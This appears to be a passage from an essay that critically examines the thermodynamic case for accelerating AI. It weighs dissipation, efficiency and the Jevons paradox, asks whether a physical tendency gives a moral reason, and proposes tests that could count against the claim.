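Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, used models of biological machinery to test whether more dissipation makes it work better. One model was of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells, using ATP as fuel. When they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. In another model, a chemical clock ticked most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. Their explanation is that performance also depends on how easily a system moves between its states, which dissipation doesn't measure.

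In AI too, the energy used on a fixed task can fall without any loss of intelligence. If the earlier estimates of progress in chips and algorithms are right, the energy needed for a given ability falls about fourfold a year.

Defenders can answer that total energy flow is what matters. *The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) explains the ecologist Howard Odum's maximum power principle, which holds that selection favours systems that increase their overall flow of energy, so efficiency and total power can rise together. *The thermodynamic efficiency of the Lorenz system* (2022) found that the two were correlated in a simple mathematical model, though with abrupt changes at certain thresholds. Cheaper computing has also led people to use far more of it. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency raises total consumption, and the pattern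 describes AI well so far.

However, the Jevons paradox depends on how much demand for answers grows when they get cheaper, which no law of thermodynamics determines. It also doesn't always hold for a whole economy. Sandberg noted in the 2010s that the world's energy use per person had stayed roughly level since the 1970s, while computers improved enormously.

### Does a tendency give a reason?

Even if physics favoured growth in intelligence, it wouldn't follow that people should help. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that infant death was natural too, and people rightly fought it. One reader of the e/acc notes made a similar objection, comparing them to a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because her body would return useful nutrients to the soil. If people can choose to slow AI down, the tendency also can't be that strong, since someone who falls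 out of an aeroplane has no choice about falling. They need some other reason to decide either way.

The movement's defenders have a better argument if they start from the survival of civilisation, which most people already want. Zhu and Zhu argue that systems which stop adapting eventually disappear, and that a civilisation that stayed small would be more exposed to pandemics and asteroid impacts. This is a real reason to want some kinds of growth, but its moral force comes from the value of survival. Whether growth helps civilisation survive is a question about risk, and the dangers of fast growth count too. Adapting also doesn't have to involve using more energy. Bristlecone pines, for example, grow extremely slowly, and some have lived for nearly 5,000 years.

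### What would count against the claim?

The general claim is hard to test because its supporters can explain almost any outcome. If a system grows, they can say it dissipates energy better, and if it doesn't, they can say some barrier stopped it. To make a prediction, they would have to say beforehand which quantity should rise, in which system and over what period.

Researchers could use an external energy source to drive many copies of a chemical mixture in the laboratory, then compare outcomes that are about equally easy to reach. If the outcomes that dissipate more heat along the way didn't form more often, England's equation would still hold, because it follows from well-established physics, but the tendency towards greater dissipation would be too weak to explain much.

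For society, the clearest evidence against the claim would be several decades in which AI became much more capable while the world's total dissipation fell, even though energy was still plentiful. Zhu and Zhu's environmentalist path would look like this. Rising energy use would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because ordinary demand for cheap and useful machines would also raise it.
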